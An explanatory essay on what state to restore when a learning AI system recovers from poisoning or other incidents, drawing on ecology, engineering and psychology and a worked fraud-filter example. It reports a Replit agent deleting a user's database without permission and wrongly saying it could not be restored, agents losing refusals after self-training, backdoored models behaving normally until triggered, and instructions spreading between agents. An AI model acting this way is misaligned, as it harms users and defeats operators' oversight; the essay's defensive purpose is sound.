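# What state to restore when a learning AI system recovers from an incident or attack

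## What an incident changes in a system that learns

In computing, recovery means bringing a system back into service after something has damaged it. Operators of ordinary software have long kept copies of the program, its settings and its data, and restored a good copy after a failure or a break-in. This is harder with an AI system that keeps changing after release, because restoring a saved copy also undoes changes that were made for good reasons, so operators first have to decide which version they want.

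A learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release through retraining, small continual updates or stored memory. An incident is any attack, fault or harmful behaviour that leads its operators to intervene. Some learning systems change several times a day. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, said in March 2026 that it trains its model on live user sessions and produces a new version every five hours.

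In a simpler, invented case, a payments company runs a filter that scores card payments for signs of fraud. Each day the filter receives a batch of 10,000 past payments, each labeled genuine or fraudulent, and each night the company updates the filter on that day's batch.

If the filter were fixed software, an engineer who suspected damage could compare the installed program with the published one, and any difference would need explaining. But the learning filter is meant to change every morning, so a difference alone is not a sign of damage. The engineer also cannot interpret the difference by reading it, because it consists of a great many slightly altered numbers. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would reveal that someone had swapped the model file between two updates. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues,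 2023) therefore goes too far, as a general rule, in stating that attacks on an AI system show only in its wrong behaviour and never in its parameters or program code. But a checksum does not help when the damage came in through ordinary training, because then the file is the one that the company's own process produced.

### The parts of the state

The state of a learning system is everything that determines what it will do and learn next. The best-known part is the weights, the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task, and the filter's nightly update is a small round of fine-tuning.

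The training algorithm also keeps optimiser values, such as a running average of the recent adjustments to each weight, which helps set the size and direction of the next adjustment. Two copies of the filter with the same weights but different optimiser values will score today's payments identically, but may score payments differently after tonight's update.

An incident can also change the stored training data and the pipeline, which is the code that collects, labels and selects examples. These are easy to forget because the running filter doesn't use them. If bad examples stay in the stored data, the model will learn from them again at the next full retraining, no matter which weights the operators have restored.

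Many newer systems also have long-term memory and search indexes. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages in a knowledge base and passes them to the model with the user's question (NIST, 2025). Changing the knowledge base changes the answers without any retraining. Agents, AI programs that take actions towards a goal, often also keep notes on earlier tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence just because the search ranks it higher.

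The state also includes instructions, especially the system prompt, a standing text that the developer places before whatever the user types. Tools and permissions are part of the state too, including the programs an agent may run, the accounts it may use, and the keys that open those accounts. A stored key can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, as Ding and colleagues note, though few people would think of a key as something the system "remembers".

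These parts feed one another. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the changeable parts of a self-improving agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the agent does things). After each task the agent moves to a new state

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. The old θ stands inside the formula for the new one. Whatever gets into the state at one step can therefore influence every later step, including steps in which the incoming data are perfectly clean.

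### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot is a saved copy of all or part of the state at one moment. Rollback means replacing the present state with a snapshot. In practice, systems differ in which parts they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve systems for saving and restoring AI agents by what they save. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the conversation and task progress but not the files the agent has been working on. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which rents out isolated virtual machines for agents, saves the machine's whole file system, memory and running programs.

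Wu and colleagues call the set of parts that a snapshot covers K. After a rollback at time t, the system resumes from a mixture:

(parts in K, as saved) + (parts outside K, in whatever condition they are) + (the outside world at time t)

A partial restore may leave the system in a state it was never in before. An agent can keep a record that a file passed inspection after the file has gone back to a version nobody inspected. The fraud filter has a milder version of this problem. If the company's nightly snapshots contain only the weights, rolling back twenty days combines weights from twenty days ago with last night's optimiser values and today's data store.

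Rolling back a system does not undo its effects on the outside world. A sent message stays sent, and a record that an agent deleted from someone else's database stays deleted unless its owner kept a copy. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning architecture, makes the same distinction between a declared digital state, which rollback can restore, and the effects of tool calls, disclosures and transactions, which rollback alone cannot undo. Undoing them takes a new action, such as a refund or a correction, and a record of which decision led to which effect. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, and none tests the reversal of an agent's outside actions once the permission behind them has lapsed. These counts reflect what researchers write about, and commercial products may do better, but they give little reason to think the problem is solved.

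### Four kinds of incident

Incidents differ in which part of the state they damage, and so in what there is to repair.

Poisoning means corrupting a system through the data it learns from. NIST describes data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters examples. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, but the aim is often to create a backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and produces the attacker's chosen behaviour under a selected condition. This condition is called the trigger.

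Suppose that on each of days 41 to 60, fraudsters get 100 poisoned examples into the filter's daily 10,000. Each is a fraudulent payment with an unusual merchant code and the label "genuine". The fraudsters want the filter to let through later payments with that code. This case is invented, but *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) cites an experimental attack on the fraud-detection algorithms that banks use.

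The other 9,900 examples may not dilute the effect of the 1% that are bad. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In the experiment closest to the filter, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When they put the patch on test images of other digits, the classifier misread 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%.

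A language model was trained on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the name "Michael" appeared. After training on those examples alone, it never did so, but with 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. When every example of a task carries the trigger, the model could learn to associate the odd behaviour with either the task or the trigger. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, teach it to associate the behaviour with the trigger. The effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it is strongest when the clean data closely resemble them. The experiments did not test a fraud filter, but a filter's legitimate payments are also examples of the same task without the trigger, so the company cannot judge the damage from the percentage of bad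 examples.

An attacker can also tamper with memory or files directly, without going through training. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* lists several ways to do this, including "knowledge poisoning" and manipulating a model after its training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, cites an attack that succeeded at a high rate with very few poisoned entries in a search database. In principle this is the easiest damage to repair, since the operators can delete the entry or replace the file. But an agent condenses its logs into facts and its successes into reusable procedures, as Ding and colleagues describe, so the contents of a poisoned note may have been copied into several other records before anyone finds it. The note may also have no effect until long after the attacker has gone.

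Some incidents have no attacker. Shao and colleagues tested models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves, and every model scored lower on safety afterwards. A computer-use agent that chose its training tasks based on its recent failures refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but did neither afterwards. Operators have nothing foreign to remove after such an incident, because the same training made the agent both better at its work and less safe, and the data can't be separated into helpful and harmful parts.

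An agent can also do harm without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on software repairs and let it distil strategies from them into memory. Before the practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in memory, it refused 54.4%, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Restoring the agent's weights would not have reversed this, because the change was in its memory.

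*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such drift happens. The agent stores the episodes that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones most similar to its present task. A customer-service agent can learn this way that refunds please people, and begin to offer them unasked. By the time a manager notices, the agent's memory needs repair and the company has already paid the refunds. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, IDC analyst Johnny Yu says the difficulty is reversing an agent's mistakes without also undoing the legitimate actions it took in the same period.

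### The fraud filter at the end of day 60

The payments company notices the attack at the end of day 60, the detection time, but the damage began on day 41, the compromise time. Operators know the detection time from their own records, but they have to work out the compromise time and may get it wrong. The company has kept taking nightly snapshots, and every one since day 41 contains some effect of the poison. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, another research firm, warns in the same ITPro article that restoring the most recent backup risks bringing the poisoning back. The filter's last snapshot from before the attack is from day 40.

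Rolling back to it discards twenty days of learning:

| Examples from days 41 to 60 | Per day | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 198,000 |

For every poisoned example, the company throws out 99 good ones. The harm from losing them depends on distribution shift, a change in the inputs or conditions a system meets compared with those it learned from. Eigner and colleagues explain that models get worse with age because the world changes, and the data change with it. If customers spent on day 60 much as they did on day 40, the lost examples may have contained little that was new. If a holiday season began on day 45, or fraudsters unconnected to the attack took up a new trick on day 50, the day-40 filter was not trained on that change.

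So the company has to choose one of four recovery targets. A recovery target is the written condition that the filter must meet before recovery counts as complete.

- The earlier-state target is the last state believed to be good before the incident, which for the filter means the snapshot from day 40.
- The clean-history target is the state the filter would have reached by day 60 had it learned from the 198,000 legitimate examples and never met the 2,000 poisoned ones.
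- The functional target is any state, whatever its history, in which the filter catches enough fraud and stays within its safety limits, such as a ceiling on the number of honest payments it blocks.
- The changed-state target is a filter deliberately different from the old one, so that the same kind of attack is less likely or less harmful, for instance one that accepts only a few examples a day from any single merchant.

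## What resilience means in engineering, ecology and psychology

Ecologists, engineers and psychologists all use the word resilience for the ability to come through a shock. They have disagreed about what counts as recovery since long before anyone had to repair a learning system, and their disagreements resemble the choice between the payments company's four targets.

"Resilience" comes from the Latin *resilire*, to rebound. The earliest scholarly use the Torrens Resilience Institute (2010) found was in 1818, when Tredgold used the word to explain why some types of timber withstand sudden, severe loads without breaking. The word still refers both to springing back and to not breaking, which are different properties.

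### Holling's two kinds of resilience

Much of the later literature starts from a distinction that the ecologist C. S. Holling drew in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He used "stability" for a system's ability to return after a disturbance to an equilibrium, a state in which it would stay if nothing disturbed it. The faster the system returns and the less it fluctuates on the way, the more stable it is. He used "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and persist, with the same relationships between the system's populations.

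*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) relabelled speed of return, together with resistance to being moved, as "engineering resilience". It used "ecological resilience" for the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into another regime, where different processes control it. A system that returns quickly is therefore resilient in one of the 1996 senses but only stable in Holling's 1973 terms, so anyone who cites Holling for a definition of resilience needs to say which one.

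An ecosystem can be resilient without being stable. When Holling wrote, the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare between outbreaks. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature fir. Fir would otherwise have crowded out the spruce and birch, so the outbreaks kept all three kinds of tree in the forest. Holling called this community highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient.

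The fisheries of the Great Lakes had the opposite combination. Lake Michigan yielded around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years, then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built. There were still very few lampreys, but Holling thought decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even those few, although the catches had shown no obvious sign of this. In Lake Erie and Lake Huron, herring and whitefish stocks that had crashed under intensive fishing stayed low even after the fishing eased.

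Removing the cause was not enough to bring those fish back, but it can be enough elsewhere. Lakes that had received sewage gradually improved once towns diverted it. Holling conceded that his sample of cases was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Whether damage reverses once its cause stops has to be checked for each system. A payments company that only blocks the fraudsters on day 60 does not yet know whether the damage they caused will reverse.

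Holling traced the disagreement to a factual assumption about how many stable states a system has. If it has only one, it will always return to that state, and only the time it takes remains to be measured. If it has several, a quick return after small shocks is poor evidence of how it would respond to a large one.

### A worked example with two stable states

A one-line equation is enough to show this:

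dx/dt = x − x³

Here x is the condition of the system and dx/dt is the speed and direction in which it changes. The system is at rest where the right-hand side equals zero, at x = −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is positive, so x rises towards 1. Above 1 it is negative, so x falls back towards 1. The point 1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is −1. The point 0 is unstable, because the slightest push sends the system towards 1 or −1. Holling calls the set of starting conditions that lead to a given stable state its domain of attraction. The domain of 1 is every x above 0.

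The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², determines the speed of return. It equals −2 at both stable points, so a small deviation u from either point shrinks according to du/dt ≈ −2u, which gives u(t) = u₀e^(−2t). The deviation halves about every 0.35 units of time in both cases, so the two states have the same engineering resilience.

Now shock the system while it rests at 1:

| Shock moves x from 1 to | dx/dt just afterwards | x settles at | Time to get within 0.01 |
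|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.171 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | +0.192 | 1 | 3.5 |
| −0.2 | −0.192 | −1 | 3.5 |

The system settles as smoothly and quickly after the last shock as after the one before it, but in the wrong place, so settling time alone would not reveal the difference. For downward shocks, the ecological resilience of the state at 1 is its distance to the border at 0, which is 1.

Multiplying the right-hand side by five raises the return rate from 2 to 10 but doesn't move the border. The system recovers faster, but it can't absorb a larger shock than before.

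Changed conditions can also move the border. With a steady downward push, the equation becomes dx/dt = x − x³ − 0.3. The upper stable point drops to about 0.79 and the border rises to about 0.34, so the margin between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.45. A shock of 0.5, harmless under the old conditions, now sends the system to the lower state. If the push is stronger than about 0.385, the upper stable point vanishes. The trout fit this pattern if fishing was the push and the lamprey was the shock.

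Restoring a backup corresponds to an operator setting x back to 1 by hand. If the push is still stronger than 0.385, x slides down again, however exact the restoration was. For the fraud filter, poisoned examples left in the data store could act as the push. The equation is only an illustration. A real filter has many weights instead of one x, and it may not have stable points, because its training data keep changing.

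Measuring ecological resilience in a real system is hard. Holling proposed two measures, the area of the domain of attraction and the height of the lowest point on its rim, but acknowledged that they require an immense amount of knowledge. The US Geological Survey's summary *Ecological resilience* (2016) adds that people can often see that a system has shifted but have trouble predicting when a shift will happen.

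### Good results with a shrinking margin

Speed of return and steady output are much easier to measure, but managers who aim for them can reduce the other kind of resilience. Holling describes grasslands in east and south Africa where herds of wild animals grazed hard and then moved on. This intermittent grazing held back the most productive grasses and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones grow. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle that grazed at a constant, moderate level. The productive grasses took over and yields went up, but a drought could now turn the land into shrubland. Holling had earlier cited a 17-year experiment in the western United States in which removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once trees were big and dense enough to take most of the moisture.

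Holling generalised from such cases in 1996, writing that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces the resilience of the part under control. He supported this with the range of internal temperatures that animals survive. The range is about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded animals, which keep their temperature nearly constant. Three groups of very different animals are weak evidence for "inevitably". Holling also recognised that birds and mammals flourish despite their narrow range. His answer was that they regulate their temperature by five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporation to burning energy, none of them notably efficient alone. On this account, tight control can work if it doesn't depend on a single mechanism.

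Results from ordinary days can mislead an operator choosing a recovery target. A restored filter may have excellent results on those days but almost no margin for an unusual one.

### Woods's four concepts

Engineers adopted the ecological idea of resilience alongside their own. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, points to *Brittle Power*, a book in which Amory and Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling. As more fields adopted the word, its uses multiplied. In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), David Woods sorted them into four groups. Woods is a systems engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations such as hospitals and control rooms cope with surprises. The examples in the right-hand column apply his groups to the fraud filter.

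| Concept | Meaning | For the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to equilibrium after a trauma | The filter's catch rate drops after a bad batch and comes back |
| Robustness | Withstanding disturbances | A batch with 1% bad labels does not change the filter's decisions |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope when a surprise exceeds the system's limits | Payments of an unknown kind arrive, and staff review them by hand while engineers adapt the filter |
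| Sustained adaptability | An architecture that keeps the ability to adapt as conditions change | Over ten years the company can replace the model, the data sources and the rules without losing the ability to do so again |

Definitions of rebound differ. Woods describes it as a return to equilibrium, while *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School's Energy Academic Group, describes it as a return to "previous function". The two are nearly equivalent for a bent beam, but a learning system can regain its old function with quite different weights, so whether a retrained model has rebounded depends on the definition. Absorbing a shock is also loosely defined. *Resilience definitions*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), notes that the concept doesn't specify how much a system may reorganise and still count as having absorbed the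 shock.

Woods himself focuses on graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundary. Every system has a boundary, because its resources are finite and the world varies. People tend to misjudge where it lies and to be overconfident about it.

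His proposed measure, the risk of saturation, compares the capacity a system has left with the capacity it will need. Suppose the payments company's reviewers can check 300 doubtful payments a day, and the filter normally sends them 200. During the attack it sends 290. Customers notice nothing because the reviewers still clear the queue every evening, but the spare capacity has fallen from 100 payments a day to 10. If the company then restores the filter's catch rate while the filter still sends 290 payments a day, its results are back to normal, but a busy weekend could bring in more payments than the reviewers can check. The company could meet any of the four recovery targets in this state unless the target specifies how much spare capacity to restore.

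Woods also describes organisations whose parts work at cross-purposes, each doing its own job well but making another's harder. This can happen in many ways with a learning system. For example, the security team could restore the day-40 snapshot in the afternoon, and the data team's nightly job could retrain it on the uncleaned data store a few hours later.

The evidence for these ideas is mainly case studies of emergency rooms, military surprises, digital infrastructure and accidents such as the loss of the Columbia space shuttle, where managers under schedule pressure discounted signs of danger. Case studies are good for showing how a collapse unfolds but less useful for predicting which of two recovered systems will collapse next. Spare capacity in a trained model is also much harder to count than hospital beds or reviewers.

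### Resilience and recovery in psychology

Psychologists began studying resilience in the 1970s, at about the time of Holling's first paper. They wanted to understand children who grew up in very bad circumstances and still became capable adults. Later researchers studied adults after a single event, such as a bereavement or a disaster. One of them, the psychologist George Bonanno, distinguished resilience from recovery in 2004.

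He distinguished recovery from resilience by the course a person's functioning takes over time. A person who recovers will function badly for months after a loss, then gradually return to the earlier level. A resilient person stays close to that level throughout, perhaps with a short disturbance. Two years later the two may be indistinguishable, so measuring their functioning only then wouldn't show which course each had taken. By this usage, a fraud filter that failed until engineers repaired it has recovered but was not resilient, whereas in Woods's list rebound is a form of resilience.

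Psychologists also disagree about what resilience is. Bonanno, Romero and Klein (2015), in *The Temporal Elements of Psychological Resilience*, found colleagues using the word for a personality trait, a process of healthy adaptation, a good outcome after adversity, and a broad cluster of capacities and resources. A researcher could test for a trait before anything bad happens, but an outcome exists only after a particular event. If resilience means the good outcome, it can't also explain why that outcome occurred.

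Bonanno and colleagues concluded that the word "resilience" is too imprecise on its own to guide research. They proposed keeping it as an umbrella term and specifying four things separately: how the person functioned before, what happened, how the person functioned afterwards, and what predicted the result. When describing what happened, they insist on asking "Resilience to what?" They also separate exposure to a harmful event from stress, the strain it causes, since two people can go through the same event and only one of them suffer. This distinction is also useful for the filter, because receiving 2,000 poisoned examples is exposure, which is separate from how far they changed its behaviour.

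Bonanno and colleagues reviewed the research on families and communities and found that most of it dealt with possible predictors of resilience, while almost none had measured resilient outcomes. Similarly, an AI supplier can list its snapshots, monitoring tools and rollback buttons, all plausible predictors of resilience, without ever having shown that a damaged system recovered.

Psychological recovery is difficult to measure. Researchers seldom have an assessment from before the event, because nobody knew it was coming, and without one they can't tell whether a person has returned to their earlier state. Many studies instead check whether the person has a diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder, but people without a diagnosis may still be doing much worse than before. Averages can also hide large differences in how individuals fare over time.

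An average can also hide a failure in the fraud filter. If 10 of a day's 10,000 payments carry the fraudsters' merchant code and the filter gets all 10 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A dashboard that tracks overall accuracy could therefore show a complete recovery even though the backdoor still works every time.

Research on children uses a standard that research on single events lacks. Developmental psychologists compared children who had lived through years of adversity with the milestones normal for their present age, because the children would have kept developing without the adversity. A fifteen-year-old who comes out of five bad years with the abilities of a ten-year-old is back at her earlier level but has not recovered. This standard is the closest these older fields come to the clean-history target, since a learning system would also have changed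 without the incident.

### From psychology to AI

In May 2024, the white paper *AI Resilience* (Spleiss, 2024) brought a definition of resilience from psychology into AI policy. The paper, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, starts from resilience as the ability to resist stressors, bounce back from them and grow from them. It cites a 2022 article by the psychologists Ruud Den Hartigh and Yannick Hill. That article's subtitle is about what psychology can learn from physics, so the idea had already moved between fields once.

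The white paper turns the three abilities into three "pillars" of AI resilience. Resistance is the ability to maintain a "required minimal performance" under intrusion, manipulation, misuse or abuse. Resilience, which names both the overall concept and this pillar, covers the time, capacity and capability needed to return to that performance after an incident. Plasticity, which replaces growth, is less clearly defined. Spleiss describes it as a gauge of the system's tolerance to "make it or break it", which permits quick action after a failure or continuous improvement.

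Chantal Spleiss was the white paper's lead author and co-chairs the working group that produced it. The following month Spleiss (2024), in *AI Resilience & Diversity*, an article on the Alliance's website, set a different return point. There a resilient system goes back to its "previous operational state", without any change in its functionality. The two versions can give opposite verdicts on the same repair. Suppose the filter caught 95% of fraud before the attack and the company requires 90%:

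| Filter after the repair | Fraud caught now | Back at "required minimal performance"? | Back in "previous operational state"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, trained on cleaned data | 92% | Yes | No |
| Day-40 snapshot, after customers' habits have changed | 84% | No | Yes, if "state" means the saved files |

The white paper's wording amounts to a functional target. The article's wording is closer to an earlier-state target, but "operational state" might also mean the old level of performance, which would make it a more demanding functional target than the white paper's. The article leaves this unclear, because a few lines later it also uses the phrase "previous performance level" to describe recovery.

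The article's medical comparison doesn't settle it either. Spleiss notes that when doctors speak of full recovery after a brain injury, they mean that the person's functions have returned, although the brain's wiring is different. She offers this as a parallel to plasticity, but she defines plasticity as recovery with functional changes, and in this example the functions were restored. A closer parallel to the brain injury would be a retrained filter with new weights and the old catch rate, and it is unclear which pillar that filter belongs to.

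The white paper also proposes a score from 0 to 10, but its example is "16:5-8-3", in which 16 is the sum of 5 for resistance, 8 for resilience and 3 for plasticity. Perhaps each pillar is scored from 0 to 10 and the total runs from 0 to 30. Spleiss gives no method for scoring the pillars, and calls for standardised metrics that do not yet exist.

Even if somebody supplied a scoring method, adding the pillars' scores would treat the pillars as interchangeable. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, 90 combinations total 16. They include 10-6-0, for a system that resists attacks very well but cannot change, and 0-6-10, for one that gives way to every attack but changes easily. Printing the three scores beside the total helps, and Spleiss intends them to show how systems differ, but a buyer who compares only totals will miss those differences.

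More plasticity may not deserve a higher score, either. The white paper itself says that lasting change can be harmful, as with trauma or a broken bone. The coding agent that lost most of its refusals of harmful requests after storing strategies in memory was highly plastic in this sense. The score also doesn't account for Bonanno's question, "Resilience to what?" A filter might tolerate random errors in its data but fail at once against a deliberate backdoor. As it stands, the proposal is a useful reminder to look at three different abilities, but it can't be used to rank systems.

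### Where the comparisons break down

In psychology, a return to baseline can only mean a return to an earlier level of functioning, because a person's earlier brain state can't be restored from a backup. Psychological definitions of resilience therefore never had to distinguish restoring the old state from restoring the old function. Both are possible for a model, and they can conflict, so a definition borrowed from psychology doesn't help the payments company choose between them.

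Copying also removes some of the psychologists' difficulties. The company can load the day-40 snapshot on a spare machine and give it any test, including one devised after the attack, whereas a psychologist cannot go back and test a patient as they were before an accident. The company can also subject a thousand copies to shocks of increasing size and see where they fail, which Holling could not do with a lake. This method finds the border only for the shocks that the testers think of, which is a serious limit if Woods is right that surprises do the worst damage.

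Copying also has a drawback, which is that the day-40 filter contains no trace of the attack. If the same poisoned examples arrived again, training would change it in much the same way. A person who gets over a swindle usually remembers it and may be more careful. In people, recovery and growth go together fairly naturally, however often studies find that growth follows trauma. After a rollback, any growth has to come from a separate decision by the operators.

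People can also report how they are. These reports are fallible, but they come from the person who feels the distress, and a psychologist can compare them with that person's sleep, work and relationships. The fraud filter produces no reports. A language model will readily describe its own condition, but training on human writing is enough to produce such descriptions whether or not they are accurate, and the incident may have altered the weights that generate them. A backdoored model can also answer questions about its health normally as long as the trigger is absent. Operators may still learn something from a model's account, especially where they can check it, as when an agent reports a missing file. But they have much less reason to treat it as evidence of recovery than a clinician has with a patient's account.

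An ecosystem has no owner who sets its purpose. A lake full of algae is as real a regime as a clear one, and in the equation −1 is as stable as 1. A poisoned filter whose backdoor survives three rounds of repair is highly resilient in the ecological sense, but its condition counts as damage because the company wanted the filter to do something else.

The contrast has limits, because many of Holling's ecosystems had managers with aims, such as a steady supply of wood or fish, and problems arose when they pursued one aim and ignored the rest. An owner's purpose can be too narrow in the same way. The payments company wants few losses from fraud, but honest customers want their cards to work, so a filter that blocks every doubtful payment would serve only the company.

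## The case for returning to the last known good state

The payments company's quickest option at the end of day 60 is to load its snapshot from day 40. Its engineers may have found the odd merchant code, but they can't rule out a second trigger, and they don't know which of the filter's many weights the poison changed. The day-40 weights contain no trace of the attack because they predate the first poisoned batch. So the company can recover without knowing everything the attack changed, as long as it knows when the attack began. If it is unsure of the date, it can go back a few days further, and it can work out in advance what it would lose by doing so.

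The company also knows how the day-40 filter behaves, because that version scored every payment on day 41 until the first poisoned batch changed it that night. A freshly repaired filter has no track record. This advantage is smaller than with ordinary software, where one version may run for months. Each version of the filter runs for one day, and each version of Cursor's model runs for about five hours. The company can partly make up for the short record by testing the snapshot before relying on it.

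Restoring saved files is also fast. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes how a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission in July 2025. The agent told him the database couldn't be restored, but Replit's checkpoints reversed the deletion. The repair didn't require knowing why the agent had deleted it. OpenAI likewise went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of a faulty update in April 2025.

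### Backward error recovery

Engineers call this method backward error recovery, and they developed it for ordinary programs half a century ago. An early account is *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), first published in 1975. Brian Randell wanted programs to survive mistakes in their design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. Nobody can write a specific repair for an undiscovered mistake, so he needed a repair that works without a diagnosis.

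His answer was the recovery block. On entering the block, the program saves its state, runs one version of some code and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries another version, written differently. If no version passes, the block reports a failure to the surrounding program.

The second version matters as much as the saved state, because a program that went back and ran the same code on the same input would usually make the same error again. Restoring the day-40 filter without cleaning the data store follows only half of Randell's method.

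*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure as a departure from correct service. In the filter, the fault is the gap that lets fraudsters submit examples, the error is in the altered weights, and each wrongly approved payment is a failure. Rollback removes the error but leaves the fault in place. The paper therefore treats fault handling as a separate part of recovery. It also distinguishes rollback from rollforward, which takes the system to a new state without detected errors.

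### The domino effect

*Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell, 2025) describes the recovery block as a strategy for isolated processes, and it works well for them. When processes exchange messages, rolling one back can force the others back too, which can force the first back further. Randell named this the domino effect.

Suppose the fraud filter and a second system that rates merchants exchange results every day and learn from each other's output. Both save a snapshot once a week, the filter on days 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38, and the merchant rater on days 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. The restored systems are consistent only if neither has learned from results that the other, in its restored state, has not yet produced.

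The filter goes back to day 38. The rater's day-42 snapshot contains filter output from after day 38, so the rater has to go back to day 35. But the day-38 filter has learned from ratings from days 36 to 38, which the restored rater has not yet made, so the filter has to go back to day 31. That sends the rater to day 28 and the filter to day 24, and so on until both have lost everything. If they had saved on the same night, the cascade would have stopped at the first step.

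In Randell's remedy, the conversation, the processes set their recovery points together, and none leaves the conversation until all have passed their acceptance tests. Another remedy is to log the messages so that a restored process can replay them and catch up. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* covers both.

After an attack, the company can sometimes relax the rule. The ratings from days 36 to 38 were clean, so keeping the day-38 filter with the day-35 rater does not reintroduce the poison. The company would still have to check that the two versions work together.

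### A rollback step by step

The operators first stop updates by switching off the nightly job and anything else that writes to the data store or to memory, while the frozen filter or a set of simple rules keeps screening payments. They also have to deal with training jobs already under way, because one that started before the rollback could finish after it and overwrite the restored weights. *MMLA* proposes giving the system a new epoch number at each reset and rejecting any result that carries an older one.

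Before overwriting anything, the operators copy the day-60 state, the data store and the logs to storage that the running system can't reach. They will need this evidence to date the attack, and later to test whether a repair removes the backdoor. They then choose the latest snapshot from before the estimated start of the attack, load it on a spare machine and test it, including on payments with the suspicious merchant code. They may still have dated the attack wrongly, or conditions may have changed since day 40.

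The operators then restore all parts of the state from the same moment: weights, optimiser values, memory, search indexes, instructions and tool settings. However, they should issue new access keys, because an attacker may have copied the old ones, and keep any security fixes made since the snapshot. A partial restore can go wrong even within a single memory record. *MMLA* describes a system that restores a record's old text but keeps its newer version number and permissions, producing a record that is neither the old one nor a valid new one.

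*MMLA* advises restoring only the smallest damaged part. This saves legitimate learning, but it requires knowing where the damage stopped, which rollback was supposed to make unnecessary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that replacing an agent's model does not remove a malicious skill, which is a stored set of instructions for some task. Restoring everything is safer until the operators have traced the damage.

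The operators also have to keep the contamination from coming back. For the filter, they can quarantine all the batches from days 41 to 60 until someone has sorted them. Agents that exchange messages are harder to protect, because a restored agent may receive the harmful instruction again from one that nobody restored. Even an agent that can only draft text can pass the instruction to one with access to files or cloud accounts.

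Matsuoka illustrates this with a calculation for two classes of agents. Within each class, a compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, so neither outbreak would last on its own. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, so the outbreak keeps growing. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store lowers the factor to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, and Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of the kind he analyses, but the example shows why restoring agents one at a time may fail.

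Finally, the operators return authority in stages. The restored filter might first score payments without deciding anything, then decide small payments, then all of them. It should start learning again last, because the damage came through learning. *MMLA* adds that the system should resume only if it passes every check the operators set beforehand. The paper's recovery steps are design advice that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

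### Why the old weights are not the old learner

*MMLA* gives an example of a rollback that restores a model's weights but not its optimiser values, so the next update produces different weights than it would after a complete rollback. A fingerprint of the weight file would still match the old one, so a match doesn't prove that the rollback was complete.

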